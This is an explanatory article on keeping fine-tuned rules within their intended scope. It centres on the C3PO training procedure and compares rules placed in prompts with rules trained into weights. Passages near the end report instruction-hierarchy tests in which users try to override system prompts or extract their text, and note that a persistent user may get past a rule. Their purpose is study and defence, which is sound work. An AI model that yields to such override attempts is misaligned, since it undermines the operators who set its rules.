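# Keeping a fine-tuned rule within its intended scope

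## What it means for a trained rule to stay within its scope

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a relatively small set of new examples. Companies and individual users do it to change how a model behaves, for instance to shorten its answers or make it follow a house style. Many of the changes people want should apply in some situations and not in others, but ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee this.

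Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, a paper on training a model from a single sentence of feedback, use the rule "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Three requests show what such a rule asks of a model:

- "Draft an email to my boss asking for Friday off." The rule applies, and the draft should contain no emojis.
- "Draft an email to my sister asking if she is free on Friday." The wording is almost the same but the rule has no bearing on it. If the model would have added a smiling face before training, it should still add one.
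- "Suggest a caption for a photo of my dog." This has nothing to do with email, and the model should write what it would have written before.

The request for Friday off is an in-scope prompt, meaning the rule should apply to it. The other two are out-of-scope prompts, on which the model should behave as it did before training. The email to the sister is also a near-scope prompt, meaning an out-of-scope prompt that resembles an in-scope one in wording or topic. The original model is the model before it was trained on the rule, and is sometimes called the base, reference or incumbent model.

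A near-scope prompt can resemble an in-scope one in different ways. Under another rule from Stephan and colleagues, the model should answer Python coding questions with only code. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" mentions Python but doesn't call for code, while a question about C++ libraries is about programming in a different language. Prompts like these cause most of the problems. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) includes a test of SERAC, a system for correcting single facts in a language model. After a correction, SERAC preserved the original behaviour on 89.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects, but on only 33.1% of unrelated questions about the same subject. The component that judged whether a correction was relevant had probably come to rely on the subject's name.

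The edge of a scope is often unclear, too. Does the emoji rule cover a chat message to the boss, or an email to the whole team with the boss copied? Whoever trains the rule has to decide, because the training examples will imply an answer either way.

A trained rule can fail in two ways. If the rule is to leave emoji out of emails to the boss, the model may still use them there, or it may also leave them out of emails to the sister. Training has to avoid both failures in the same model, since either is easy to avoid alone. A model left untrained will treat every out-of-scope prompt exactly as before, and a model trained hard enough never to use emoji will follow the rule in every email to the boss.

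*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) reports both extremes in experiments that replaced facts stored in language models. When a tight limit was placed on how far training could change the weights, the model failed to learn the new facts. With no limit, it learned them well, but its accuracy on all other facts fell to almost zero. Something similar seems to hold for behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, after calibration for a given pair of domains, a fully fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers inside the training domain is enough to predict its rate outside. This relationship was largely the same across model families, sizes and training settings. If it carries over to ordinary rules, training for longer or more gently mostly trades one failure for the other, and reducing both requires changing the data, the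 training objective or which part of the model is trained.

### How training changes a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A change in behaviour is a change in these probabilities. The model computes them using its weights, usually billions of them in current models, and it uses the same weights for every prompt, including those involving the boss, the sister and the dog.

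Supervised fine-tuning works from prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable, by lowering the loss

L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the desired answer. Prompts missing from the training data do not enter into it at all, so whatever happens to them is a side effect.

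Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, a better one (y⁺) and a worse one (y⁻). For the emoji rule these could be the same email to the boss without and with a smiling face. The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Its loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

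Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was originally. At the start both fractions equal 1, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the emoji-free email and halves that of the other. With β = 1 the loss falls to 0.223. With β = 0.1 it falls only to 0.626, and pushing the two answers further apart can still lower it much further. A small β therefore allows a larger departure from the original model. Each training step raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, with larger steps for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

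The DPO loss compares the model being trained with the original model, but only on the prompts in the preference data. If those prompts all involve emails to the boss, the loss does not directly limit changes in how the model writes emails to anyone else.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to the training prompts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective for language models also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured on the same prompts.

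Any of these methods can update all the weights or only some. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most common way of doing the latter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. Where the model used to compute W₀x from an input x, it now computes

h = W₀x + BAx

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original behaviour, and removing the added matrices, known as an adapter, restores it. LoRA limits how many numbers training may change, but it does not limit which prompts the change affects, because the term BAx is added to the computation for every input.

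### KL divergence

To keep a model close to its original behaviour, or to check whether it stayed close, one needs a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same options it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

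Take the last token of the email to the sister, and suppose for simplicity that there are two options. The original model ends with a smiling face with probability 0.9 and with a full stop with probability 0.1. After training on the emoji rule the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Then

KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the trained model first, the same shift comes to 0.044 nats. The difference between the two orders is small here, but it widens as the change grows. If the original model used an emoji half the time and the trained model does so 1% of the time, the divergence is 1.61 nats with the original model first and 0.64 with the trained model first.

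This is because the formula averages over the first distribution, so it gives most weight to options which that distribution makes likely. If the original model comes first, the divergence is large when the trained model has stopped doing something the original did often. If the trained model comes first, it is large when the trained model has started doing something the original rarely did. When a rule against emojis spills over, it removes a habit, so the divergence is larger with the original model first. When a rule adds a habit, such as closing every legal answer with a disclaimer, spillover produces a larger divergence with the trained model first. The reinforcement-learning objective that Rafailov and colleagues start from puts the trained model first, while work on model editing has tended to put the original first.

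### Where the problem comes from

The requirement that a change leave everything else alone comes from model editing, a line of research that took shape around 2020 and at first dealt mainly with isolated errors and outdated facts. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) asked how to correct a network's mistake on one input without affecting its output on others, a requirement they called locality. They explained that in most networks every prediction depends on all the weights, so correcting one can disturb the rest. In one experiment, they used plain gradient descent to make an image classifier assign a new, randomly chosen label to a single picture. The classifier's error rate on the whole test set was 6.3% before editing, and such an edit changed it by 3.8 percentage points on average. To limit these side effects, they trained the network in advance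 with an objective that included the KL divergence between its predictions before and after an edit.

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) set out three requirements for a model edit, using the example of a model that still named Theresa May as the British prime minister. After the edit, the model should answer "Boris Johnson" to the question it got wrong (reliability) and to a rephrasing such as "Who is the UK PM?" (generality). Its answer about which team Messi plays for should not change (locality). Mitchell and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the single corrected example tends to fail on generality and locality. Editing research has traditionally tested these three properties, according to the review of the field in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

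Work on model editing moved from facts to behaviour between 2022 and 2024. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SERAC, defined the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct output the edit changes. It used "hard out-of-scope" for inputs that look as if they belong in that set but don't. The paper tested edits to opinions as well as facts. In one example, an edit made a small chatbot that had said it loved bananas say it disliked them, with the aim of leaving its views on other topics unchanged.

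In the same year Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, wrote corrections in the form "if condition c, then consequence q". One of their examples tells a model that food described as "the bomb" is good. It should apply to "The tacos were the bomb" and not to "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant". Their system estimates separately whether the condition holds and what follows if it does:

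output = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x)

In this formula, g is the estimated probability that the condition is true of the input x, I is the prediction that takes the consequence into account, and f is the original model's prediction. When g is near 1, the output follows the rule, and when g is near 0, it follows the original model. A trained rule should behave in much the same way, but ordinary fine-tuning has no separate g, so the same weights must represent both the rule and the conditions under which it holds.

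*DUnE* (Akyürek, Pan and colleagues, 2023) then widened the notion of an edit to any sentence that asks for a change in a model's output, including preferences, and introduced a benchmark of 951 such edits with additional questions to detect damage outside their scope. Stephan and colleagues studied general rules of conduct, like the one about emojis, and proposed a training procedure, C3PO, to keep them within their scope. Such rules are harder to contain than facts in at least one respect, because emails to the boss can be about anything, while only a fairly narrow range of questions depends on who is prime minister.

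### Spillover, forgetting and intended generalization

Spillover, also called overgeneralization or leakage, is a change in behaviour on out-of-scope prompts. It differs from forgetting, which is a loss of ability. A model that has stopped putting emojis in emails to the sister can still produce them on request and is no worse at arithmetic or translation, so a test of its abilities would not detect the spillover.

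De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, separately measured how often an edited model keeps its original predictions on other inputs and how much its test performance drops. The two measures can differ considerably. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, fine-tuned a model on medical questions and then tested it in other fields. Its accuracy there rose by 1.1 points, so by that measure there was no forgetting. Yet the model changed its answers to 9.9% of the questions, which they call the update's leakage. Most of these changes, 7.7% of all the out-of-scope questions, were switches between right and wrong answers that largely cancelled out in the average.

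Even an improvement can count as spillover. De Cao and colleagues argue that an edit should preserve a model's existing predictions because, in production, people may have analysed and tested them at length. In that setting, nobody has checked the new answer, even if it is better. This matters less to a developer who only wants the most accurate model, and a test of accuracy may be enough for that purpose.

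Spillover also differs from intended generalization, in which the model applies the rule to in-scope prompts that were absent from the training data. If every training example was an email in English, an email to the boss in Spanish should still have no emojis. Spillover is awkward to prevent because in both cases the model extends a pattern beyond its examples, and only the intended scope distinguishes the two. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a model trained to answer whether a text was a cyber attack. Such training is meant to help the model catch attacks it has not seen. But the model also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation, apparently because it had inferred from its examples that the job was to detect harm in general.

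## The C3PO procedure, from one sentence of feedback to a trained rule

A model extends whatever pattern it finds in its training examples, so those examples have to show where a rule stops applying as well as what it requires. Stephan and colleagues presented the first complete procedure for doing this, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. C3PO needs only one sentence of feedback from a person. A helper model turns that sentence into example prompts on both sides of the rule's boundary, and training then combines a preference loss with a term that keeps the model close to its original behavior.

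The numbers are now dated. They come from one small 2023 model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has about seven billion weights, and GPT-4 was both the helper and the judge. The design is less dated, since a newer model can take over either role.

### From a sentence to a dataset

Take the rule that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and nothing else. C3PO builds the training data for it in six steps:

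1. GPT-4 proposes categories of prompts slightly broader than the rule's subject. For this rule they include "Data structures in various languages" and "Statistical computing in different environments". Each category must leave room for questions the rule does not cover, and GPT-4 revises those that don't.
2. Within each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
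3. Within the same categories, it writes near-scope prompts, such as the question about C++ libraries for trees.
4. Unrelated prompts come from the Open Instruction Generalist dataset, an existing mixture of questions, chat and mathematics. "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is one example. The procedure uses the same unrelated prompts for every rule.
5. The original model answers all the prompts.
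6. The original model then revises its in-scope answers. It receives the prompt, its earlier answer and the feedback, writes two or three sentences on what needs to change, and produces a new answer.

Each rule had 960 near-scope and 960 unrelated prompts. Stephan and colleagues used 80% of the prompts in each of 32 categories for training and validation and kept the rest for testing.

Steps 2 and 3 draw on the same categories so that the model can't separate in-scope prompts from the others by topic. If every in-scope prompt were about data structures and every other prompt about history, the model would learn to answer any programming question with bare code. When both kinds of prompt come from "Data structures in various languages", the model has to detect whether the user wants Python code.

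GPT-4 determines where the rule applies by writing the prompts, so the small model only has to follow the rule on prompts where it certainly applies. The small model writes all the answers, so they stay in its own style. If GPT-4 had written them, training would have taught the small model GPT-4's habits along with the rule.

GPT-4 can still misjudge whether a prompt falls within the rule's scope. Putting an in-scope prompt among the near-scope ones trains the model to ignore the rule where it should follow it. GPT-4 therefore checks its own near-scope prompts, guided by a worked example that contains a deliberate mistake. In the example, the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus aircraft, but the draft list includes a news article about an Airbus crash caused by a quality problem. The revised list changes this to a Boeing crash.

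The instructions also tell GPT-4 to avoid borderline cases. In-scope prompts must be so clearly inside the topic that a person editing the answers would always have to change them, and near-scope prompts so clearly outside it that the person never would. This makes the examples reliable, but none of them cover the boundary of the scope. For the emoji rule, an email to the whole team with the boss copied would belong in neither set, so the trained model's behaviour there would depend on how it generalized. Anyone who cares about such a case would need to add examples by hand.

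### What the loss does

Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

L_C3PO = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope)

The DPO term trains the model to prefer the revised answer over the original answer on each in-scope prompt. It is the only term that teaches the rule. The two supervised terms raise the probability of the original model's own answers to the other prompts. They have little net effect at the start of training, because the model already gives roughly those answers. Once the DPO term's weight updates begin to change the model's answers to the other prompts, the supervised terms push those answers back toward the originals.

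How hard the DPO term pushes depends on β, the setting that controls how far DPO lets a model move from the original. Stephan and colleagues worked out where this leads for data of C3PO's kind, in which the better answer always comes from one source and the worse answer from another. Write π₀ for the original model and π⁺ for the same model when it revises an answer under the feedback. Given two answers y and y′, one from each source, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y is the revised one:

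P(y is the revised answer) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), with r(y) = log( π⁺(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

This is exactly the form of preference that DPO assumes, with r as the hidden score of an answer. Putting that score into the known solution of the DPO objective gives the model that training would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimization:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( π⁺(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )^(1/β)

With β = 1, the result is π⁺, a model that answers straight away as the original model would after revision. A smaller β exaggerates the difference between revised and original answers, so the trained model can follow the rule more often than the revisions it learned from. Suppose the original model gives bare code in 10% of its answers to Python questions, and its imperfect revisions do so in only 60%. The trained model would give bare code 60% of the time with β = 1, about 95% with β = 0.5, and practically always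 with β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments.

Accidental differences grow in the same way. If a phrase appears in 50% of original answers and 60% of revised ones, the formula with β = 0.1 raises its frequency to 98%. One pass over a small dataset will not get that far, but the formula shows which way DPO pushes and suggests why the method needs something to limit that push.

Leaving out both supervised terms turns C3PO into plain DPO, which did badly in the experiments. If only the near-scope term were left out, a model could still answer questions about Haiti as before but apply the Python rule to every programming question. Without the unrelated term, the training examples would cover only prompts in or near the rule's scope, so the model's behaviour on distant subjects could change. Stephan and colleagues report that both terms' weights had to be above zero, but they don't give separate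 scores for leaving out each term.

They set λ₁ to 0.2 and found that its exact value mattered little. The near-scope weight, λ₂, mattered much more. Raising it above 0.1 sharply reduced how well the model followed the rule in scope and barely reduced spillover any further. This makes sense because near-scope and in-scope prompts look alike to the model, so training it strongly to keep its old behaviour on near-scope prompts also affects its behaviour on in-scope ones. They also tried replacing the supervised terms with a full KL divergence, but the model then followed the rule less well.

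### How the experiments scored a rule

The test covered 100 rules, each meant to apply only in some contexts. The researchers wrote half of them and GPT-4 wrote the other half. Some were everyday preferences, such as vegetarian recipes for family dinners or rhymes in every haiku. Others were deliberately odd, such as speaking like a pirate when the subject is cars.

Every score compares the trained model's answer with the original model's answer to the same prompt. A simple program could check compliance with 14 of the human-written rules, for instance by looking for the word "lol". For these rules, the score was 1 if only the trained model's answer followed the rule, −1 if only the original model's answer did, and 0 if both or neither did. For the remaining rules, GPT-4 rated on a five-point scale which answer followed the feedback better, and the researchers rescaled its rating to run from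 −1 to 1.

Three summary scores follow from these comparisons:

- S_in is the average score on in-scope test prompts. Higher is better.
- S_out is the average absolute score on near-scope and unrelated test prompts. Lower is better, and a move away from the rule counts as much as a move towards it.
- S_overall = (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2.

For C3PO, S_in was 0.563 and S_out was 0.150, so S_overall is (0.563 + 0.850) / 2 = 0.7065.

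An S_in of 0.563 means that GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers slightly above "better" on average, since its scale assigns 0.5 to "better" and 1 to "much better". It does not mean that the model followed the rule 56% of the time. An untouched model has an S_overall of 0.5, because its S_in is 0 and its S_out is also 0, leaving aside random variation between its answers. An S_overall below 0.5 is therefore worse, by this measure, than leaving the model untouched.

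### Results over 100 rules

Stephan and colleagues compared C3PO with five alternatives on the same model. Two put the feedback in the prompt without changing the weights, and told the model to apply it only where relevant. One of these also made the model reason about relevance before answering. Two others used context distillation, here supervised fine-tuning on the revised in-scope answers, so that the model would give them without seeing the feedback. The version "with negatives" also trained on the original answers to near-scope and unrelated prompts. The last used DPO on the in-scope pairs alone.

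| Method | S_in | S_out | S_overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 |
| Context distillation with negatives | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 |

Prompting produced the strongest compliance and nearly the worst spillover. Asking the model to reason first halved the spillover but reduced compliance so much that the overall score fell slightly. Presumably, reasoning often led a model of this size to skip a rule that did apply. These two rows are the most likely to be out of date, since newer models handle conditional instructions much better.

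The four trained models compare two training methods, context distillation and DPO, each with and without the original answers as a restraint. Adding the restraint cut S_out from 0.269 to 0.133 for context distillation and from 0.517 to 0.150 for DPO. Most of the protection against spillover therefore came from the near-scope and unrelated examples, which worked with either method. With the restraint, using DPO instead of distillation, as C3PO does, raised compliance (S_in) from 0.367 to 0.563 at almost the same S_out.

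In the table, DPO alone changed behaviour outside the scope more than C3PO did, as expected, but surprisingly it also did much worse inside the scope, and its overall score was lower than an untouched model's. The paper's sample answers suggest a reason. One rule asked for a question-and-answer format in a health clinic's brochures. When asked to discuss how to develop a chatbot for health insurance, the model trained with DPO alone used the format anyway and wrote one near-identical question after another about what the chatbot could "handle". The C3PO model answered the same prompt with an ordinary numbered discussion, much like the original model's. This suggests that the supervised terms also kept the model writing sensibly.

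In the abstract, Stephan and colleagues describe C3PO as complying "comparably" to prompting while reducing overgeneralization by 30%. The table shows a larger reduction of 70%, from 0.503 to 0.150. But compliance, measured by S_in, was 0.114 lower than with prompting, a difference that "comparably" understates.

A plot of the individual rules showed that, with the older methods, the better a model learned a rule, the more its behaviour changed out of scope. With C3PO, out-of-scope change rose much less steeply. Changing the data and the loss thus weakened the kind of link between in-scope and out-of-scope behaviour that *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* later found in ordinary fine-tuning.

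### Adding two rules together

People rarely want only one rule. C3PO trains each rule as a separate LoRA adapter, which raises the possibility of combining rules without training again. If two rules have the adapters B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, a layer with both in place computes

h = W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Stephan and colleagues tried this with 20 rules in ten pairs. The combined models followed both rules almost as well as the models trained on each rule separately, and out-of-scope change did not increase.

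This result is encouraging, but the experiment used only two rules, which leaves little room for interference. It does not show what happens with ten or twenty rules, where small amounts of spillover from each adapter could add up, or what happens when two rules apply to the same request and conflict. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) trains one adapter for each written skill in an agent's library and loads an adapter when it is needed, instead of summing them. That limits interference, but something outside the model then has to decide which adapter a request needs.

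### Limits of the evaluation

GPT-4 wrote half the rules, wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and judged most of the answers, so its blind spots could affect the training data and the test in the same way. The test prompts also came from the same categories as the training prompts, so the scores measure how well the boundary held on new questions in familiar categories. They may overstate how well the method handles kinds of near-scope requests that GPT-4 did not generate. The researchers also chose the training settings using ten of the human-written rules.

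The judging question doesn't suit prompts outside the scope well. GPT-4 had to decide which of two answers implements the feedback better "given the prompt". If a history answer needlessly took on the style of a rule about Python, a judge could reasonably call the feedback irrelevant and rate the answers equal, which would leave the spillover uncounted. Random variation, however, raises S_out, because S_out averages absolute values and chance differences between two answers add up instead of cancelling. The results don't include an S_out for the original model compared with a second set of its own answers, so it is hard to tell how much of C3PO's 0.150 is noise.

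S_out also measures change only in the behavior the feedback addresses. For a rule against emojis, it would detect emojis disappearing from emails to the sister, but not those emails becoming stiffer, shorter or less accurate. DPO can amplify accidental differences of this kind, so the score misses the changes that are most concerning with that loss.

The prompts were also simple, because GPT-4 was instructed to write self-contained requests of one to three sentences that made clear whether the rule applied. In real use, a person may mention their boss early in a conversation and ask for "a shorter version" six messages later, or paste in a long thread whose recipient appears only in the header. C3PO's training and test prompts did not include such cases.

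S_overall weights compliance and spillover equally, and a different weighting can alter the ranking. C3PO beats an untouched model only if a given amount of unwanted change outside the scope does less than 3.75 times as much harm as the same amount of wanted change inside it does good (0.563 divided by 0.150). For someone who emails the boss twice a week and uses the model all day for other things, out-of-scope requests could easily outnumber in-scope ones by more than that. But near-scope prompts are far more common in the test than in most people's use, so this person would probably see less spillover than S_out suggests. How serious the change is also matters, since a stray emoji does less harm than a missing disclaimer. Anyone using these scores to choose a method should set the weights for the case at hand.

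### Later work

There seems to be no published rerun of the 100-rule experiment on a newer model. Research on training from written feedback has continued, mostly with other aims. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) uses a step similar to C3PO's revision step: the model rewrites an answer in response to written feedback, then learns to produce the rewritten version through supervised fine-tuning. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that reducing mixed comments to a single number can be arbitrary, and instead conditions the model on the comments themselves during training. Both aim to get more out of feedback, whereas C3PO aimed to limit where feedback takes effect. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), names four challenges across the field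 (the quality of feedback models, the design of tools, hostile feedback and the lack of formal guarantees) but does not include keeping feedback within its scope.

Some of this work improves on parts of C3PO. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) strengthens context distillation by having the model learn from its own attempts instead of a fixed set of answers. This method outperformed older ones on the trained tasks and preserved other abilities better, although a test of abilities can miss spillover. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) takes its data from the edits that simulated users make to a model's drafts, with preferences that depend on the kind of document. Such edits could help with the borderline cases that GPT-4 leaves out. For example, a user who keeps removing emojis from emails to the boss but leaves them in emails to the team has shown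 where the rule stops.

Evidence from a different setting supports C3PO's central idea of training on the original behaviour alongside the new one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied four behaviours that two models learned under a fixed system prompt, and found that preserving the default behaviour during training confined the new one. It is less clear how best to preserve the default. Usama and Qadir tested rule-like and medical updates on multiple-choice questions. When they mixed in the original model's answers, at least 6.5% of out-of-scope decisions still changed, and a KL penalty on suitable prompts did considerably better.

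## Choosing between a prompt and training

C3PO trains a rule into a model's weights from a sentence of feedback. A developer can instead put that sentence in the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the conversation with every request. This takes minutes, needs no training data and is often enough.

Adding a rule's text, c, to the prompt changes the original model's probability of giving answer y to request x from π₀(y|x) to π₀(y|c, x). The weights stay the same, and the model has to judge from c and x whether the rule applies to each request. Training changes the probability to π(y|x), where π has new weights and c is no longer part of the input. The trained model therefore relies on the scope its training examples implied instead of the rule's wording. It also uses the new weights for every request, including those the rule was not meant to cover.

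A prompted rule can affect answers outside its intended scope only while it is in the prompt, whereas a trained rule keeps affecting them until someone changes the weights again. In their survey, Tayal and colleagues similarly distinguish written criticism at run time, which redirects a single episode, from training on that criticism, which affects all later interactions.

| | Rule in the prompt | Rule in the weights |
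|---|---|---|
| Cost per request | The model processes the rule's text every time | Nothing extra after training |
| Speed of change | Minutes | Hours or days, with new data and tests |
| Removal | Delete the text | Remove the adapter, or return to earlier weights |
| Visibility to an auditor | The auditor can read the rule | The auditor has to infer it from training data and behaviour |
| Resistance to being overridden | Varies widely between models | Partly survives a contrary prompt |
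| Long conversations | Often weakens | Can weaken too |
| Many rules at once | Full compliance falls steeply | Little evidence beyond two rules |

A short rule in a prompt costs almost nothing, but a long one can become expensive over many requests. If a company adds a 2,000-token style guide to 50,000 requests a day, its model processes 100 million extra tokens daily. Providers can reduce the bill by storing the processed form of a prompt that doesn't change. Training also has a recurring cost, because the company has to repeat it whenever it moves to a new model, while a prompt usually needs only light editing.

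A prompt is easier to audit, but its text shows only what the operator asked for, so an auditor still has to test what the model does. Users may also extract the text. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this exposure, delay and serving cost among the reasons for moving instructions into the weights.

### Over-application in recent models

Stephan and colleagues found in 2024 that putting a rule in a small model's prompt changed many answers the rule did not apply to. Newer models still have this problem, at least for preferences whose limits the model has to infer.

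The best recent evidence comes from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair include the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. The user has plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn in the second.

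When Claude Opus 5 had four replies to choose from, it picked a suitable one in both situations. When it had to write its own, it advised the user who had little credit to skip the urn and buy coffee at another shop later. Claude Opus 5 was right on both halves of 66.4% of pairs when choosing a reply, but only 9.3% when writing one. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 57.9% and 17.9%. The two formats use different scoring rules, so the size of these gaps is only approximate. The usual error in written answers was to use the preference in both situations, which happened in 71.0% to 92.0% of scored pairs across the eight models.

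A stricter instruction, which distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it applied, helped somewhat. The share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference both times fell from 71.0% to 54.0%, and its success rate rose to 26.8%. But in multiple choice, the instruction made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference when they should have.

These results don't show that GPT-6 Astra would take the emojis out of an email to the sister. The rule about the boss has a stated scope, unlike a taste for good coffee. Lu and colleagues also deliberately kept the topic the same in both situations, and they counted a preference as used even when a response relied on it only implicitly. Current models might do much better on the rules from the 2024 test.

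A common remedy is to add a stored preference to the prompt only when it seems relevant. That works poorly if the filter looks only at the topic. A classifier that saw the preference and the request, but not the situation, marked the preference for use in both halves of 99.4% of the *PairPref* pairs. Leaving out unrelated material is easier, but *OP-Bench* (2026) found that many memory systems retrieved memories with no bearing on the request, and that models gave more attention to the memories than to the request, even after adjusting for length. Attention scores are weak evidence of what causes an answer, but removing irrelevant text is sensible anyway.

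### Many rules and conflicting instructions

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules at once. A program checked every rule, such as avoiding a certain word or ending with an exact sentence. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules, it never met them all, and the other four models did so in at most 1.9% of essays.

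Some decline is unavoidable as rules are added, because an essay that breaks one rule fails as a whole. If failures were independent, a rate of 93.8% perfect essays with 10 rules would mean about 99.4% compliance per rule, and the same compliance with 40 rules would give 77% perfect essays. The actual rate was 23.8%, or about 96.5% per rule, so compliance per rule fell as the list grew, even though the added rules were mostly simple ones about single words.

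All of Eliav's rules applied to every essay. A prompt full of conditional rules is harder to follow, because the model also has to decide which rules are relevant. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 test that gives some idea of the difficulty. It used long instructions from real applications, which mixed formatting, content and conditions, and even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them. Kutomanov also warns about scoring. For answers written to follow ten instructions, a model acting as judge reported 65.7% full compliance, while a program found 21.3%.

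The kind of rule matters as well as the number of rules. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined how closely an agent that helps people reflect followed its system prompt. The agent kept 72% of its replies in one study within a two-sentence limit, and used its scripted ending in 98% of sessions. Instructions about manner worked much less well. An instruction to challenge participants, included in only one of two versions of the prompt, made no difference. A prompt may therefore be enough to limit length but not to change temperament.

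Adding a system message can also make a model worse at its task. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text, and all of them lost between 30% and 70% of their task accuracy when given a system message to follow. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 83.1 to 52.4. These messages were demanding, and a short rule about emojis would presumably reduce accuracy far less.

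A user may also ask for something that the system prompt forbids. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on such conflicts for the security company HiddenLayer. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases, ranging from 98.3% for GPT 5.4 down to 60.4% or lower for weaker models. They kept to restrictions on topic and stance in 93.8% of cases, but obeyed a ban on using any tools (outside functions that a model can call) in only 53.2%.

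Adding firmer clauses, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of requests. A stricter version that also prescribed the exact refusal scored 85.0%, but the scoring counted any answer without that refusal as a failure, so the model may have followed the rule itself just as well. Every test had only one user message, so someone who keeps arguing for twenty messages may get around the rule more often than these figures suggest.

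### Long conversations

Models tend to follow a rule given at the start of a conversation less reliably as the conversation continues. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which a user set a constraint in the first message. Across ten open-weight models and one proprietary model, compliance with a single constraint fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. When the user added constraints one by one, up to three, the average drop was 63%. Replacing an old constraint with a new one brought compliance back to its starting level, so the models could still follow a new instruction late in the conversation.

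Forgetting explains little of this drift. When Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, asked models to recall a rule they had just broken, the models could do so in 88.6% of failures. Some of the seven models they tested hardly drifted, with compliance ranging from 62.4% to 100%. *ContextEcho* (2026) also found broken format rules across 23 frontier models in long coding sessions.

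The easiest remedy is to repeat the rule. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share of them that models met by 22.3 percentage points. An application can do this automatically, though it uses more tokens.

Training does not guarantee that a rule will persist either. The effect of *DIAL* (2026), a trained method for steering answers towards a chosen concept, weakened over a ten-turn conversation. Its training data contained only single-turn answers, and adding earlier turns before half the training requests reduced the weakening. Training data for a rule meant for long conversations should therefore include long conversations.

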